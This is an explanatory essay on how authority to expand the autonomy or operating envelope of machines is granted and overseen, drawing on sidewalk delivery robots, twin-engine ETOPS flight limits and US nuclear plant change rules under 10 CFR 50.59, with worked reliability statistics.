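# Who approves more autonomy for robots and drones

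## Autonomy levels, operating envelopes and the roles in approving a change

Robots, drones and driverless vehicles seldom start work with all the autonomy their makers intend. A company or public agency first lets the machine run under close supervision in a narrow setting. Later, someone decides whether it may work with less supervision, in more places or on tasks with more serious consequences. Aviation, nuclear power, road transport, medicine and the armed forces have each had to settle who decides, and their answers differ. Comparing those answers requires only a few terms, and a sidewalk delivery robot can illustrate most of them.

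Coco Robotics, an American company, builds and runs small robots that deliver restaurant meals along city sidewalks. When the delivery platform DoorDash began using them in Los Angeles and Chicago in April 2025, people piloted them remotely. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) describes pilots who watched the camera and sensor feeds and took control at places such as busy intersections. Ten months later, Coco Robotics launched a new model, Coco 2, which it presented as a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy" (Coco Robotics, 2026). *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that the new robot no longer relies on remote drivers and may use bike lanes and streets, where the law allows, at up to 13 miles per hour. Both accounts of Coco 2 rely on the company's own claims, and the company still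 used remote operators after the launch. One of them was directing a Coco robot in Chicago when it hit a bus shelter on 24 March 2026, the company told the reporter of *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (GRASP Lab, 2026), a news article that a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory republished.

A robot's autonomy level is how much it decides and does without a person approving or supervising it, stated on a defined scale. Replacing the remote pilot with software raises that level. *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, from RoboticLab's teaching wiki, lists several scales, and the same number means different things on each. A car at level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineers' association, drives itself and signals the driver to take over when necessary. A ship at level 3 on the International Maritime Organization's scale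 has no crew aboard, but a person on shore controls it.

The engineers Sheridan and Verplank devised an older, finer scale with ten levels, which Theunissen and Suarez explain in their chapter of *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves; at level 6 it goes ahead unless a human vetoes the action within a set time. At a crossing, a level 5 robot would wait for a remote operator's approval, while a level 6 robot would go unless the operator stopped it in time. If one tired operator is watching a dozen screens, level 6 can come close to full autonomy. Theunissen and Suarez also rate each function separately, which shows differences that a single level for the whole machine would hide. An aircraft may compare its planned and actual positions with no human involvement (level 10), while its conflict-warning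 system only suggests how to avoid a conflict (level 4) and leaves the pilot to act.

The move onto the street widens the robot's operating envelope, which is the range of places, conditions, tasks, speeds and fleet sizes within which a machine may act. For road vehicles, the usual term is operational design domain. Autonomy level and operating envelope are related. On the SAE scale, cars at levels 4 and 5 both drive without help from a person, but a level 4 car does so only in certain areas or circumstances.

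### Ways to expand

An expansion is any change that raises the autonomy level or widens the operating envelope. Coco's launch combined six kinds of expansion. The table lists them alongside the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) permit rules, *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021). Those rules still informed the city's framework in September 2025, according to a council motion by Hernandez (2025).

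| Kind of expansion | Coco's plans in 2026 | Los Angeles rules of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Less supervision | Software in place of remote drivers | Permit covers control by a person or by partial or full automation; no separate approval for passing from one to the other |
| New places | Roads and bike lanes; new cities after about a week of mapping | Operator names its service areas; limits on the number of neighbourhoods; limited use of the roadway where there is a sidewalk |
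| Graver tasks | Groceries and pharmacy goods as well as meals | Operator reports for whom it delivers |
| More machines | Thousands of robots by the end of the year | Revised application before any increase in the permitted fleet |
| New software | New driving system, with practice in simulated streets | No separate approval |
| Learning in use | Data from the whole fleet improve its AI | No separate approval |

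The city has the most control over what an inspector could check from the kerb (how many robots there are, where they go and how fast) and the least over changes inside the machine, which it may have no occasion to ask about until the permit's yearly renewal. Other places have set similar limits. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that Glendale, next to Los Angeles, let two companies field 30 robots each for a year under agreements that can end on 30 days' notice. But new software can raise the autonomy level or widen the operating envelope without any visible sign, and in a fleet that learns in use, this can happen without anyone deciding when.

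Combining several kinds of expansion makes failures harder to explain. If a robot is running new software on a new kind of street without a remote driver and hits a cyclist, the investigator has to consider three changes that could have caused the crash. A company that changed one thing at a time would learn more from each failure, but it would wait longer for revenue.

### Roles and grades of separation

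Four roles recur when an expansion needs approval. The developer designs the machine and changes its software. The operator runs it day to day and gains from its use. The assessor examines the evidence for an expansion and reports on it, but does not decide whether to allow it. The authoriser has the power to permit, refuse or withdraw the expansion.

In Chicago, Coco is both developer and operator. The city's business department licensed it in November 2024, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*, and is therefore the authoriser, although the City Council can end the whole pilot programme. The transportation department is the closest to an assessor. When the council passed the programme in 2022, that department committed to studying whether the robots could work safely "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to the City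 of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*. It also manages the permit terms jointly with the business department, so assessing and deciding are not fully separate.

Aviation keeps developer and operator further apart. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards body ASTM, distinguishes authority (the power to decide), responsibility (the duty to carry a task through) and accountability (the obligation to answer for the result). They argue that automation can hold authority and responsibility, but that it seems logical that only a person or an organisation can be accountable. On that view, expanding a machine's autonomy transfers authority to it, while a human organisation remains accountable for the results.

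An authoriser can be more or less independent of the operator. In the least independent arrangement, one person fills both roles. For example, a fleet manager can decide that each remote driver will watch ten robots instead of two, and nobody else has to agree. A better arrangement is to give the decision to a safety chief who reports to the board instead of the head of operations. The safety chief can then refuse an expansion that the head of operations wants, but is still not fully independent because the same revenue pays both their salaries.

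Under delegated approval, company staff exercise a public authoriser's power. They have a duty to the authority but are paid by the applicant, and how well this works depends on which of the two can end their careers. An outside body with its own employer and budget is formally the most independent of the operator. Formal independence can be misleading, however, because under self-certification permission rests on the applicant's own statement that it meets the rules. The operator then in effect decides, even if a public office issues the approval document.

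An independent authoriser may still rely on an assessor that is not independent. LADOT is an outside body, but it relies on operators to describe their own collisions. As a safeguard, an operator that falsifies data can lose its permit and may not reapply for at least a year.

### Why separate the operator from the authoriser

The case for separating these roles starts with the fact that some people bear the risks of a change without sharing its benefits. Coco Robotics promises a lower cost per mile and deliveries up to 50 percent faster than with its earlier model. The company and its customers get those benefits, while pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who ordered nothing bear part of the risk. More than 4,600 people had signed a petition to halt the Chicago programme until the city had evaluated its impact, the petition's organiser told CBS News. They had few other ways to influence a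 decision that others would make.

Suppose an expansion is worth *g* to the operator and *b* to everyone else, and carries an expected harm *h*, of which the operator bears a share *s* through damages, repairs and lost business. An operator that considers only its own gains and losses expands whenever *g* > *sh*, but the expansion is worth having overall only if *g* + *b* > *h*. If *g* = 100, *b* = 20, *h* = 200 and *s* = ¼, the operator expands because its gain of 100 exceeds its expected loss of 50, but the operator and the public together are an expected 80 worse off.

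One could try to raise *s* instead of moving the decision outside the company. Los Angeles does this in part, since LADOT makes operators indemnify the city and carry at least $1 million in liability insurance. If *s* were 1 and the operator estimated *h* correctly, this argument for an outside authoriser would no longer hold. Neither condition is safe to assume. Injured people have to bring a claim and win it, and a young company may fail before it pays. The operator also has a reason to underestimate *h*, and liability corrects the estimate only after somebody has been hurt.

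The same algebra also implies that an operator left to itself may expand too little if *b* is large. It would be large if every robot trip replaces a car trip, as Ali Kashani, chief executive of Coco's competitor Serve Robotics, argues. Outside authorisers have interests too. Chicago's working group supported the pilot partly because it would keep the city competitive in a new market, and an official who expects blame for every crash and no credit for faster deliveries has a reason to refuse too often.

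Separation also leaves the authoriser with less knowledge of the system. The developer knows the software best, the operator knows the streets, and the authoriser may know neither well. Blanks and colleagues already see a gap between developer and operator, because the capabilities of an automated system may be less clear than those of a conventionally certified aircraft. Part of the burden of defining the system's limits therefore falls on the manufacturer. An outside authoriser is even further removed from the system. It can hire experts or demand documents, but the best experts often work for the applicant.

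Approval also takes time. LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices Version 1.0 Permit Application* allows 15 to 20 business days to process a complete application, which is modest for a yearly permit but very slow for software that changes every week. Public bodies also fall behind in setting up and reviewing their programmes. In San José, officials were still drafting a permit scheme when Coco and Serve already had 35 robots in the city, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. In Los Angeles, the city had not reassessed its programme's outcomes since adopting it, according to the Hernandez motion.

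### Standing approvals and switches during a mission

The authoriser can avoid much of the delay by approving a range in advance and letting the operator move within it. Airlines work this way. Blanks and colleagues describe how the operator writes its procedures into an operations specification, which the regulator approves and through which automation receives authority to act. The approval holds for every flight until someone amends or withdraws it. During a flight, the pilot can take authority back from the autopilot and later return it without consulting the regulator. In the navigation system that Theunissen and Suarez describe, the pilot can override the planned path, for example by setting a new heading, or switch off automatic navigation and steer by hand.

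A delivery robot makes the same kind of switch when it stops at a roadworks barrier and signals a remote operator for help. When the operator hands control back, the robot's autonomy rises again, but this is not an expansion because the standing approval already allows that level. If the operator let the robot continue down a street outside the permit, that would be an expansion, however brief.

Raising autonomy and lowering it call for different rules. It makes sense to let the operator, and often anyone supervising the machine, restrict it at once, but to require the authoriser's consent to lift the restriction, because people remain exposed while a restriction waits for permission. On 22 March 2026, two days before the Coco crash, a Serve robot went through the glass of another Chicago bus shelter, and the company quickly changed its software to slow its robots near shelters. If that change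 had taken three or four weeks to process, the robots would have kept passing shelters at the old speed. LADOT has a similar rule for emergencies. When it gives notice, operators must remove all robots from an area and may not send them back until the city agrees.

Less autonomy is not always safer, though. Kashani blamed the Serve crash on three sensors failing together. Coco's spokesman said that dull light had made the glass hard for its robot's sensors to detect, and that the remote operator had then chosen to steer through the shelter. Two crashes cannot establish whether people or software drive these robots better, but Coco's shows that putting a person in control does not necessarily put a robot in a safe state. A fleet of thousands may also have too few staff to take over if every robot requests help at once.

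### The rule of three

Operators usually support a request for expansion with a record of trouble-free running. How much such a record proves is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each round that a robot makes has the same probability *p* of ending in a failure, and the rounds are independent of one another. The chance of *n* rounds without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a run would turn up only one time in twenty:

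(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 rounds without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is 3 in 10,000 rounds. A fleet of 1,000 robots making ten rounds a day each completes 10,000 rounds daily, so this record is still compatible with three collisions a day across the fleet. To bring the bound down to one collision a year for that fleet, the operator would need about eleven million collision-free rounds.

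The rule also depends on assumptions that are hard for real fleets to meet. Someone has to define a failure beforehand and record every one. Coco's spokesman called the shelter crash the first incident "of this kind" in more than a million miles, but that count depends heavily on how broadly "kind" is defined. An operator that restarts its count after each crash will eventually have a failure-free run to report. The rule also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful because rain or flat light can make the same pane of glass hard to see for every robot that passes it. The two Chicago crashes happened within two days of each other, both under cloud at about 35 degrees Fahrenheit, which may be coincidence.

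The most important assumption is that the machine and its setting stay the same, because otherwise the *n* rounds don't all measure one *p*. An expansion deliberately breaks this assumption. A million miles on sidewalks, many of them with a remote pilot, put no bound on the failure rate of an unsupervised robot in a bike lane at 13 miles per hour. Strictly, *n* returns to zero after each change, so it hardly has time to grow for a fleet that learns continuously. In practice nobody discards the old miles entirely, but someone has to argue that they still count. That argument belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers and regulators call a change material when it is so large that the earlier approval no longer covers the machine. The operator is usually the first to judge whether a change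 is material, and in doing so decides whether the authoriser will hear of it.

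## Long flights on two engines: a limit widened in steps

Aviation regulators have long had to decide how far a good record justifies a wider operating envelope, and they have answered with numbers in one case, the limit on how far from an airport a two-engine airliner may fly. If one engine fails over an ocean, the crew must reach a runway on the other, which has more time to fail if the diversion is longer. The rules for these flights are called ETOPS, which once stood for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. They widen the operating envelope without changing the autonomy level, since the crew fly the aircraft as before.

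American regulators set the original limit in 1953, requiring airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, flying in still air with one engine out. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a legal history of ETOPS, links the limit to the piston engines of the time, which failed about once every 4,000 hours. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in the 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relaxed the limit for jets with three engines.

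Jets with two engines had to wait until 1977, when the FAA let some of them fly up to 75 minutes from an airport on routes to the Caribbean, where airports were plentiful and the weather mild. When Boeing asked for a longer limit in 1980, the agency's head, Lynn Helms, replied that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine jets fly long routes over water. He later said he worried less about engine reliability than about whether one engine could keep a damaged aircraft flying while also powering its electrical systems, hydraulics and de-icing.

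The first passenger flight under the ETOPS rules left Boston for Paris on 1 February 1985, with eleven FAA representatives on board watching the engine readings. It went no farther than 75 minutes from an airport and shortened the route by only 76 nautical miles. In June of that year the FAA published guidance that allowed 120 minutes, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only on days when the usual diversion airports were unavailable. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) made the guidance a regulation and allowed flights beyond 180 minutes in some remote regions, up to the limit of the aircraft's systems.

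The industry helped to write these limits. The FAA kept the power to decide, but it relied on the applicants' knowledge to set the terms. An association of American airlines requested the 207-minute step in 1999, after working out the criteria with pilots' associations and Boeing, according to an FAA notice. A working group drafted the 2007 rule, and the FAA put the draft out for comment largely unchanged. The group had more than 50 members, who came from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions, regulators and groups supporting the families of accident victims.

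### Separate approvals for the aircraft and the airline

An airline needs two approvals before it can use the longer routes. The manufacturer obtains one for a particular combination of airframe and engine, and the airline obtains the other for its own maintenance, planning and crews. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), the guidance that introduced the 120-minute step, required the aircraft's documents to state that the manufacturer's approval "does not constitute approval to conduct extended range operations".

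For the type approval, the FAA first checks whether the aircraft could survive a long diversion, which partly answers Helms's objection. The aircraft needs at least three independent electrical generators. If it depends on an auxiliary power unit (a small extra turbine), that unit must start after hours in the cold at high altitude. The cargo hold's fire suppression system must last 15 minutes longer than the longest permitted diversion.

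The FAA then examines the service record. The world fleet of that airframe and engine should normally have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours, where an engine-hour is one engine running for one hour. Specialists study the cause of each in-flight shutdown. The FAA lists the necessary corrections in a document that sets the approved configuration, maintenance and procedures. An aircraft without those corrections may not fly the longer routes.

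The airline has to show that it can keep the aircraft as reliable as the type approval assumes. Under the 1988 guidance, it needed twelve months' experience with the same airframe and engine before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another twelve months at 120 minutes before it could fly 180. It also had to monitor engine condition and oil consumption, train its crews and dispatchers, and choose diversion airports with acceptable weather. It had to fly at least one validation flight before approval. The FAA grants permission by amending the airline's operations specification, so an airline may have to keep a given model near land even if another airline flies the same model across the Pacific. The FAA can shorten the wait for a well-prepared applicant, and Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) describes an accelerated path that lets an airline start at up to 180 minutes.

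In 1985 the FAA also assigned assessment and approval to different people. A specialist group judged engine reliability and local inspectors made recommendations on the airline, but two higher-level directors had to agree to the approval. All of them worked for the agency, although their data came largely from manufacturers and airlines.

### The shutdown rates

The 1985 guidance relied on engineering judgement supported by statistics. In 1988 the FAA tied the steps to measured engine shutdown rates: about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180. The 2007 rule added a rate of 0.01 for approvals beyond 180 minutes. Defense Daily calculated that, at 0.01, an airliner making eight-hour flights would have one shutdown in about 6,200 flights.

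A simplified calculation shows why a longer diversion calls for a lower rate. Let *r* be the chance that an engine shuts down in any hour, and *T* the longest diversion in hours. Either engine may fail first, so the chance of a first failure is 2*r* per flight hour. The chance that the other engine then fails during the diversion is about *rT*. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both engines is:

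2*r* × *rT* = 2*r*²*T*

For piston engines in the early 1950s, the shutdown rate *r* was 1/4,000 per hour and the diversion time *T* was 1 hour, which gives one double failure in 8 million flight hours. DeSantis reports the same figure and adds that a fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would average one double failure every sixteen years. Because *r* is squared, halving the shutdown rate allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk.

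The table applies this formula to the later steps. It also gives the failure-free engine-hours needed to support each rate with 95% confidence, by the rule of three (3/*r*).

| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Failure-free engine-hours needed | Chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 60,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 150,000 | 1 in 417 million |
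| Beyond 180 minutes (here, ten hours) | 0.01 | 300,000 | 1 in 500 million |

The first result equals the maximum that the 1985 guidance allowed for losing both engines from independent causes. A fleet would have to fly 300 million hours without a double failure to demonstrate this directly. Single shutdowns are thousands of times more common, so counting them instead is practical.

But real fleets do have shutdowns, and the FAA compares their measured rate with the threshold, which is a weaker test than the rule of three. Five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours give a measured rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.042. The FAA partly offsets this uncertainty by requiring corrections for the causes it finds. Even for 120-minute approval, a manufacturer whose fleet is above 0.02 must list corrections that would lower the rate to 0.02.

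European regulators wanted the permitted rate to fall gradually from 0.014 to 0.01 as the diversion lengthened from three hours to ten. The FAA preferred a single figure, arguing that at 0.01 the engines are no longer the main risk and the system with the shortest endurance should set the limit. The table supports that view, since ten hours at 0.01 carries slightly less risk of a double failure than three hours at 0.02.

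All of this depends on the engines failing independently, which they don't always do. In 1983, a unit conversion error left a Boeing 767 with half the fuel it needed when it took off from Ottawa, and both engines stopped. In 2001, an Airbus A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic because of a leak. Both crews glided to a runway. Counting single-engine shutdowns would not have predicted either event. The FAA responded in 2007 by requiring new designs to warn the crew when fuel runs too low to complete the flight.

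### When the rate gets worse

The FAA tracks shutdowns as a twelve-month rolling average. If the rate for an aircraft type's worldwide fleet rises above its limit, the agency asks the manufacturers how they will reduce it. It can then order corrections or withdraw the type's ETOPS approval.

The FAA treats individual airlines more cautiously, because a small fleet can exceed the limit by bad luck. In its example, 100 two-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year, and can have seven shutdowns while staying below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten such aircraft accumulate only 73,000 engine-hours, so one shutdown raises the airline's rate to 0.014 and keeps it above the limit for a year. Airlines and manufacturers feared that regulators would revoke approvals because of such figures. The FAA answered that it would not revoke an approval for a high rate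 alone. The airline must investigate each shutdown and report its corrections. If more shutdowns reveal a common cause or a systemic fault, the FAA may shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the approval.

This leaves much to judgement, and the pilots' union ALPA asked how far an airline could exceed the limit before the FAA acted, and what the FAA would then do. The FAA set a somewhat higher rate at which an airline must review its whole operation, but no rate at which it automatically loses permission. A fixed rule would be easier to enforce, but it would also punish small airlines for chance events and might give them a reason to argue about what counts as a shutdown.

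The FAA once considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The agency credits the design changes and maintenance that manufacturers introduced to stay within the limits, though engines might have improved somewhat without the limits.

### The Boeing 777: tests in place of service

Boeing wanted airlines to fly the 777 on long ocean routes from its first day in service, before it had a service record. The FAA agreed to consider other kinds of evidence, an approach now called early ETOPS. In *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops*, published by The Seattle Times in 1993, Boeing told its critics that it would run more than 70 new tests on the engines and more than 140 on other systems. It argued that most problems would show up well before passengers flew.

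The method requires the manufacturer to show how the new design avoids the failures of earlier aircraft, test any technology that is new to the company, and check that the maintenance procedures work. The version the FAA codified in 2007 includes 3,000 cycles of starting the engine, running it at high power and shutting it down. Test crews also fly simulated diversions with failed systems. A reporting system tracks problems before approval and after the aircraft enters service.

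At the end of May 1995, the FAA approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. The agency had previously required two years of service first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Allows Boeing 777 to Fly Longer Routes* (1995). The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet* reported that United Airlines planned its first 777 passenger flight for 7 June.

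According to the aviation reporter Guy Norris, European regulators would allow no more than 120 minutes at entry into service, and wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before allowing 180 minutes for the version with General Electric engines. Ron Woodard, who ran Boeing's airliner business, replied that the company had done everything necessary for 180 minutes.

The Europeans had a point statistically. Even if each test cycle were equivalent to a flight, 3,000 cycles without a failure would show only that an engine fails less than once in 1,000 flights. The 180-minute standard of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours means one shutdown per engine in 6,250 eight-hour flights. But the Europeans' own condition would not have shown that an engine met the standard either, because 50,000 engine-hours without a failure support a rate of only 0.06 per 1,000 hours. Those hours could still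 expose a seriously flawed design, since an engine ten times worse than the standard would probably shut down about ten times in that period.

The case for the 777 therefore rested mainly on engineering. Boeing had identified the known causes of failure and designed them out. Pilots' unions later questioned how thoroughly the method checked this. During the 2007 rulemaking, ALPA asked for a major inspection of the test aircraft after its demonstration flights. The FAA refused because a few hundred flight hours cause too little wear for such an inspection to reveal much. That is reasonable, but it also means the flights provide little evidence of durability.

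The later record supports the FAA's decision. In March 2003 a United Airlines 777 lost an engine over the Pacific and flew 177 minutes on the other to reach Hawaii. DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address, although he excluded several crashes that he attributed to other causes, such as pilot error. The method is weaker when regulators have no earlier design to learn from. Boeing also designed its 787 for these routes from the outset, and in January 2013 regulators grounded it after two failures of its lithium-ion batteries, which were new to airliners.

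### A count that could support a decision

ETOPS can use numerical limits partly because engine shutdowns are easy to recognise and crews report them. But airlines complained that a draft of the 2007 rule would count events in which the crew had not shut the engine down. The FAA decided to exclude engines that relight automatically but count any case in which a pilot switches an engine off and on again, however briefly. An engine that keeps running without producing the desired thrust does not count, although it may be of little use in a diversion. The FAA examines those cases separately when it approves a type.

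The fleets are also large enough to give a meaningful count within a useful time. The FAA's example fleet of 100 aircraft would reach 250,000 engine-hours in about four months, while the fleet of ten would need more than three years. Pooling records from every airline in the world gives even a small operator a type approval based on ample data.

Finally, the machine stays much the same while the hours accumulate. The approval covers a specific airframe and engine in a documented configuration, which is why the FAA's decision of May 1995 applied only to 777s with Pratt & Whitney engines. The current regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, does let the FAA accept fewer than 250,000 engine-hours if the manufacturer can point to relevant experience on another aircraft. The FAA decides how much of that experience to accept, and a significant portion of the total hours must still come from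 the aircraft under review.

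## Changes to nuclear plants: which ones the operator may approve

Like an aircraft with an ETOPS approval, a nuclear plant has a documented configuration, but it runs for decades, and its operator constantly replaces equipment and rewrites procedures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets the operator make some of these changes without prior review and requires a licence amendment for others. Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) defines which changes need an amendment, and the operator decides whether a particular change is one of them.

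New steam generators failed at San Onofre, a plant on the California coast, and a dispute over the rule followed. The operator, Southern California Edison, had installed them without an amendment for the design change. One leaked in January 2012, and neither of the plant's two reactors ran again. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined whether Edison had needed an amendment, and whether the NRC could have found the problem by reviewing one.

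### Screening and the eight criteria

Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment, its procedures and the calculations showing that they will work in an accident. The operator keeps this report up to date, and 50.59 uses it as the baseline for judging changes. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects what a part of the plant is designed to do, how the part does it, or the analysis showing that the part will do it.

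The operator first screens each proposal to see whether it is a change in this sense. Replacing a part with an identical one counts as maintenance and needs no evaluation. If a proposal may have an adverse effect, the operator's staff write an evaluation. They must apply for an amendment if the change alters the technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits. They must also apply if the change would do any of the following:

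1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
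7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
8. depart from a calculation method that the report relies on.

If none of these applies, the operator may go ahead. It keeps the written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary within 24 months.

Under the eighth criterion, an operator may adjust part of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. In comments on draft guidance that the NRC published, one reader suggested an example that passes, in which the operator runs the same method on a workstation instead of a mainframe and the results never differ by more than 1%. Switching to a different method fails, even if the new method is more accurate, unless the NRC has approved it "for the intended application". Among physical changes, replacing a backup pump with one that broke down several times as often would fail the second criterion.

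The words "more than minimal" were added in a 1999 revision. Before that, according to the Federal Register (1998), an operator needed approval if a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, wrote the detailed guidance on the new test, and the NRC endorsed it in 2000. An inspector who had used that guidance told the inspector general that it was too vague and that the rule should give "more than minimal" a numerical value.

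The NRC delegates so much because there are so many changes to review. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that operators carry out about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year, or about 49,000 in total nationwide. If the NRC spent one working day on each, it would need more than 200 people full time. Only about one screening in 95 leads to a full evaluation, so operators settle nearly all cases at the first step.

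### New steam generators at San Onofre

A steam generator is a large heat exchanger. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them, and the steam drives the turbines. The tube walls also keep the radioactive water in.

Edison ordered four replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2004, in a project it expected to cost about $680 million. They were as tall as the old ones, but each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. They also had a different alloy and redesigned bars to stop the tubes vibrating. In June 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would replace the generators under 50.59. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them under the rule, and only six had done so after an amendment.

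Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, report that Edison saw a need to amend only the technical specifications on tube inspection and repair and on peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. Edison's screening of the design itself identified three matters for evaluation, all calculation methods. Edison marked the first seven criteria "N/A" and answered "no" to the eighth.

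Three NRC inspectors checked Edison's use of the rule in August and September 2009, just before installation began. The steam generator package was one of 35 items in their sample. Two of the inspectors had been fully qualified for about 14 months, and the third was still in training. The inspector who led the review of the package had come to the job straight from college and remembered spending two or three days on the review. The team reported no significant findings.

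On 31 January 2012, after Unit 3 had run for 11 months with its new generators, a tube leaked and the crew shut the reactor down. Edison put the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit. The wear on other tubes was more worrying than the leak. More than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against adjacent tubes, and eight failed pressure tests, so they could have failed in some accidents. Unit 2 had two tubes with similar wear.

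Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for 150 days and then inspect it again. It had replaced the generators without asking permission, but in April 2013 it applied for a licence amendment to lower the unit's power limit. The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that the NRC's process for deciding on a restart was itself a licence amendment, which would give the public a right to request a hearing. An NRC licensing board agreed on 13 May 2013. On 7 June, Edison announced that it would close both reactors, without giving a reason in its letter to the NRC. The NRC's commissioners later vacated the board's ruling because the closure had made it moot.

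### What wore the tubes

The tubes bend into a U at the top of the generator. Steam and water rushing past a tube can amplify its vibration until it swings hard, which engineers call fluid-elastic instability. Designers guarded against tubes swinging out of the plane of the U and assumed that the same measures would stop them swinging within it. That assumption proved wrong at San Onofre, where Mitsubishi had modeled the flow incorrectly and its bars pressed too lightly on the tubes to hold them. According to Dapas and colleagues, nobody had seen this kind of instability in a nuclear plant's steam generator before.

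The NRC therefore held that Edison's handling of 50.59 had no bearing on the leak. Other rules require an operator to verify a design before considering whether it needs a license amendment, and the NRC cited Edison for failing to do so, a violation of low to moderate safety significance at Unit 3. An operator could complete every 50.59 form correctly and still install a bad steam generator. This argument concerns only the cause of the wear, and an outside review would still give a second chance to find a mistake, regardless of who made it.

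### Whether Edison needed an amendment

Edison argued that it did not. The dispute was about ABAQUS, a computer program that Edison had used for stress calculations in place of an older one, ANSYS. Edison treated the switch as a revision of the existing method. NRC inspectors decided in 2012 that ABAQUS was a new method, and that Edison should have shown that the NRC had approved it for the purpose. They called this a minor violation because the NRC had accepted ABAQUS at other plants for "similar applications".

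The inspector general objected that the rule uses the word "intended", not "similar". The NRC's regional office answered that its approval of ABAQUS at another plant, Comanche Peak, met the rule. Two of the agency's own specialists thought the inspectors should not have closed the matter.

The inspector general also found at least 14 changes of method that Edison's screening had not mentioned. NRC staff lacked the information to say whether Edison should have listed them. The rule requires a written record when an operator evaluates a change, but not when it screens one out. The inspector general concluded that there was "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right in 2009 to accept Edison's decision.

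In March 2015 Dapas and colleagues nevertheless judged that the decision was consistent with the rule and that the rule was adequate even for major components. They were not outside reviewers, since all three ran NRC offices and the inspector general had criticised the work of two of those offices. Their review led to 17 actions, including better training for inspectors and corrections to the guidance. The NRC (2015) presented these actions as improvements to "already effective tools".

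### Whether a review would have caught the flaw

The former head of the NRC's regional office told the inspector general that the generators as designed were "basically unlicensable". He said reviewers would have noticed that the design allowed steam to make up 95% of the flow around the tubes by volume, when no other plant exceeded 90%. His former deputy also thought the NRC would have rejected the design. After the leak, an NRC researcher ran his own model of the flow and found inconsistencies with Edison's, so an independent check could expose at least part of the error.

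These officials were speaking with hindsight. The NRC's review guidance contained little on tube vibration, and even in 2015 the available design tools did not fully cover the kind that occurred. The former regional head accepted that an amendment review would not validate a design. The former director of reactor regulation said 50.59 was never meant to stop an operator from buying bad equipment.

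A reviewer would probably not have predicted the vibration. It would have been easier to notice that the generators were outside the industry's experience, and that could have prompted questions before installation. No one can know whether the answers would have changed the design. Dapas and colleagues proposed similar guidance, under which reviewers would first ask whether a design resembles ones that have worked, and examine it in detail if it does not.

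### The operator as classifier

An operator that classifies its own changes has reasons to call them small, since a big change needs a license amendment, which brings an NRC review, public notice and a chance for opponents to request a hearing. The NRC can see when an operator treats a small change as a big one, because it receives an application, but it may never look closely at a big change treated as a small one. "They screwed it up and we didn't pick it up," a senior NRC official told the inspector general about San Onofre.

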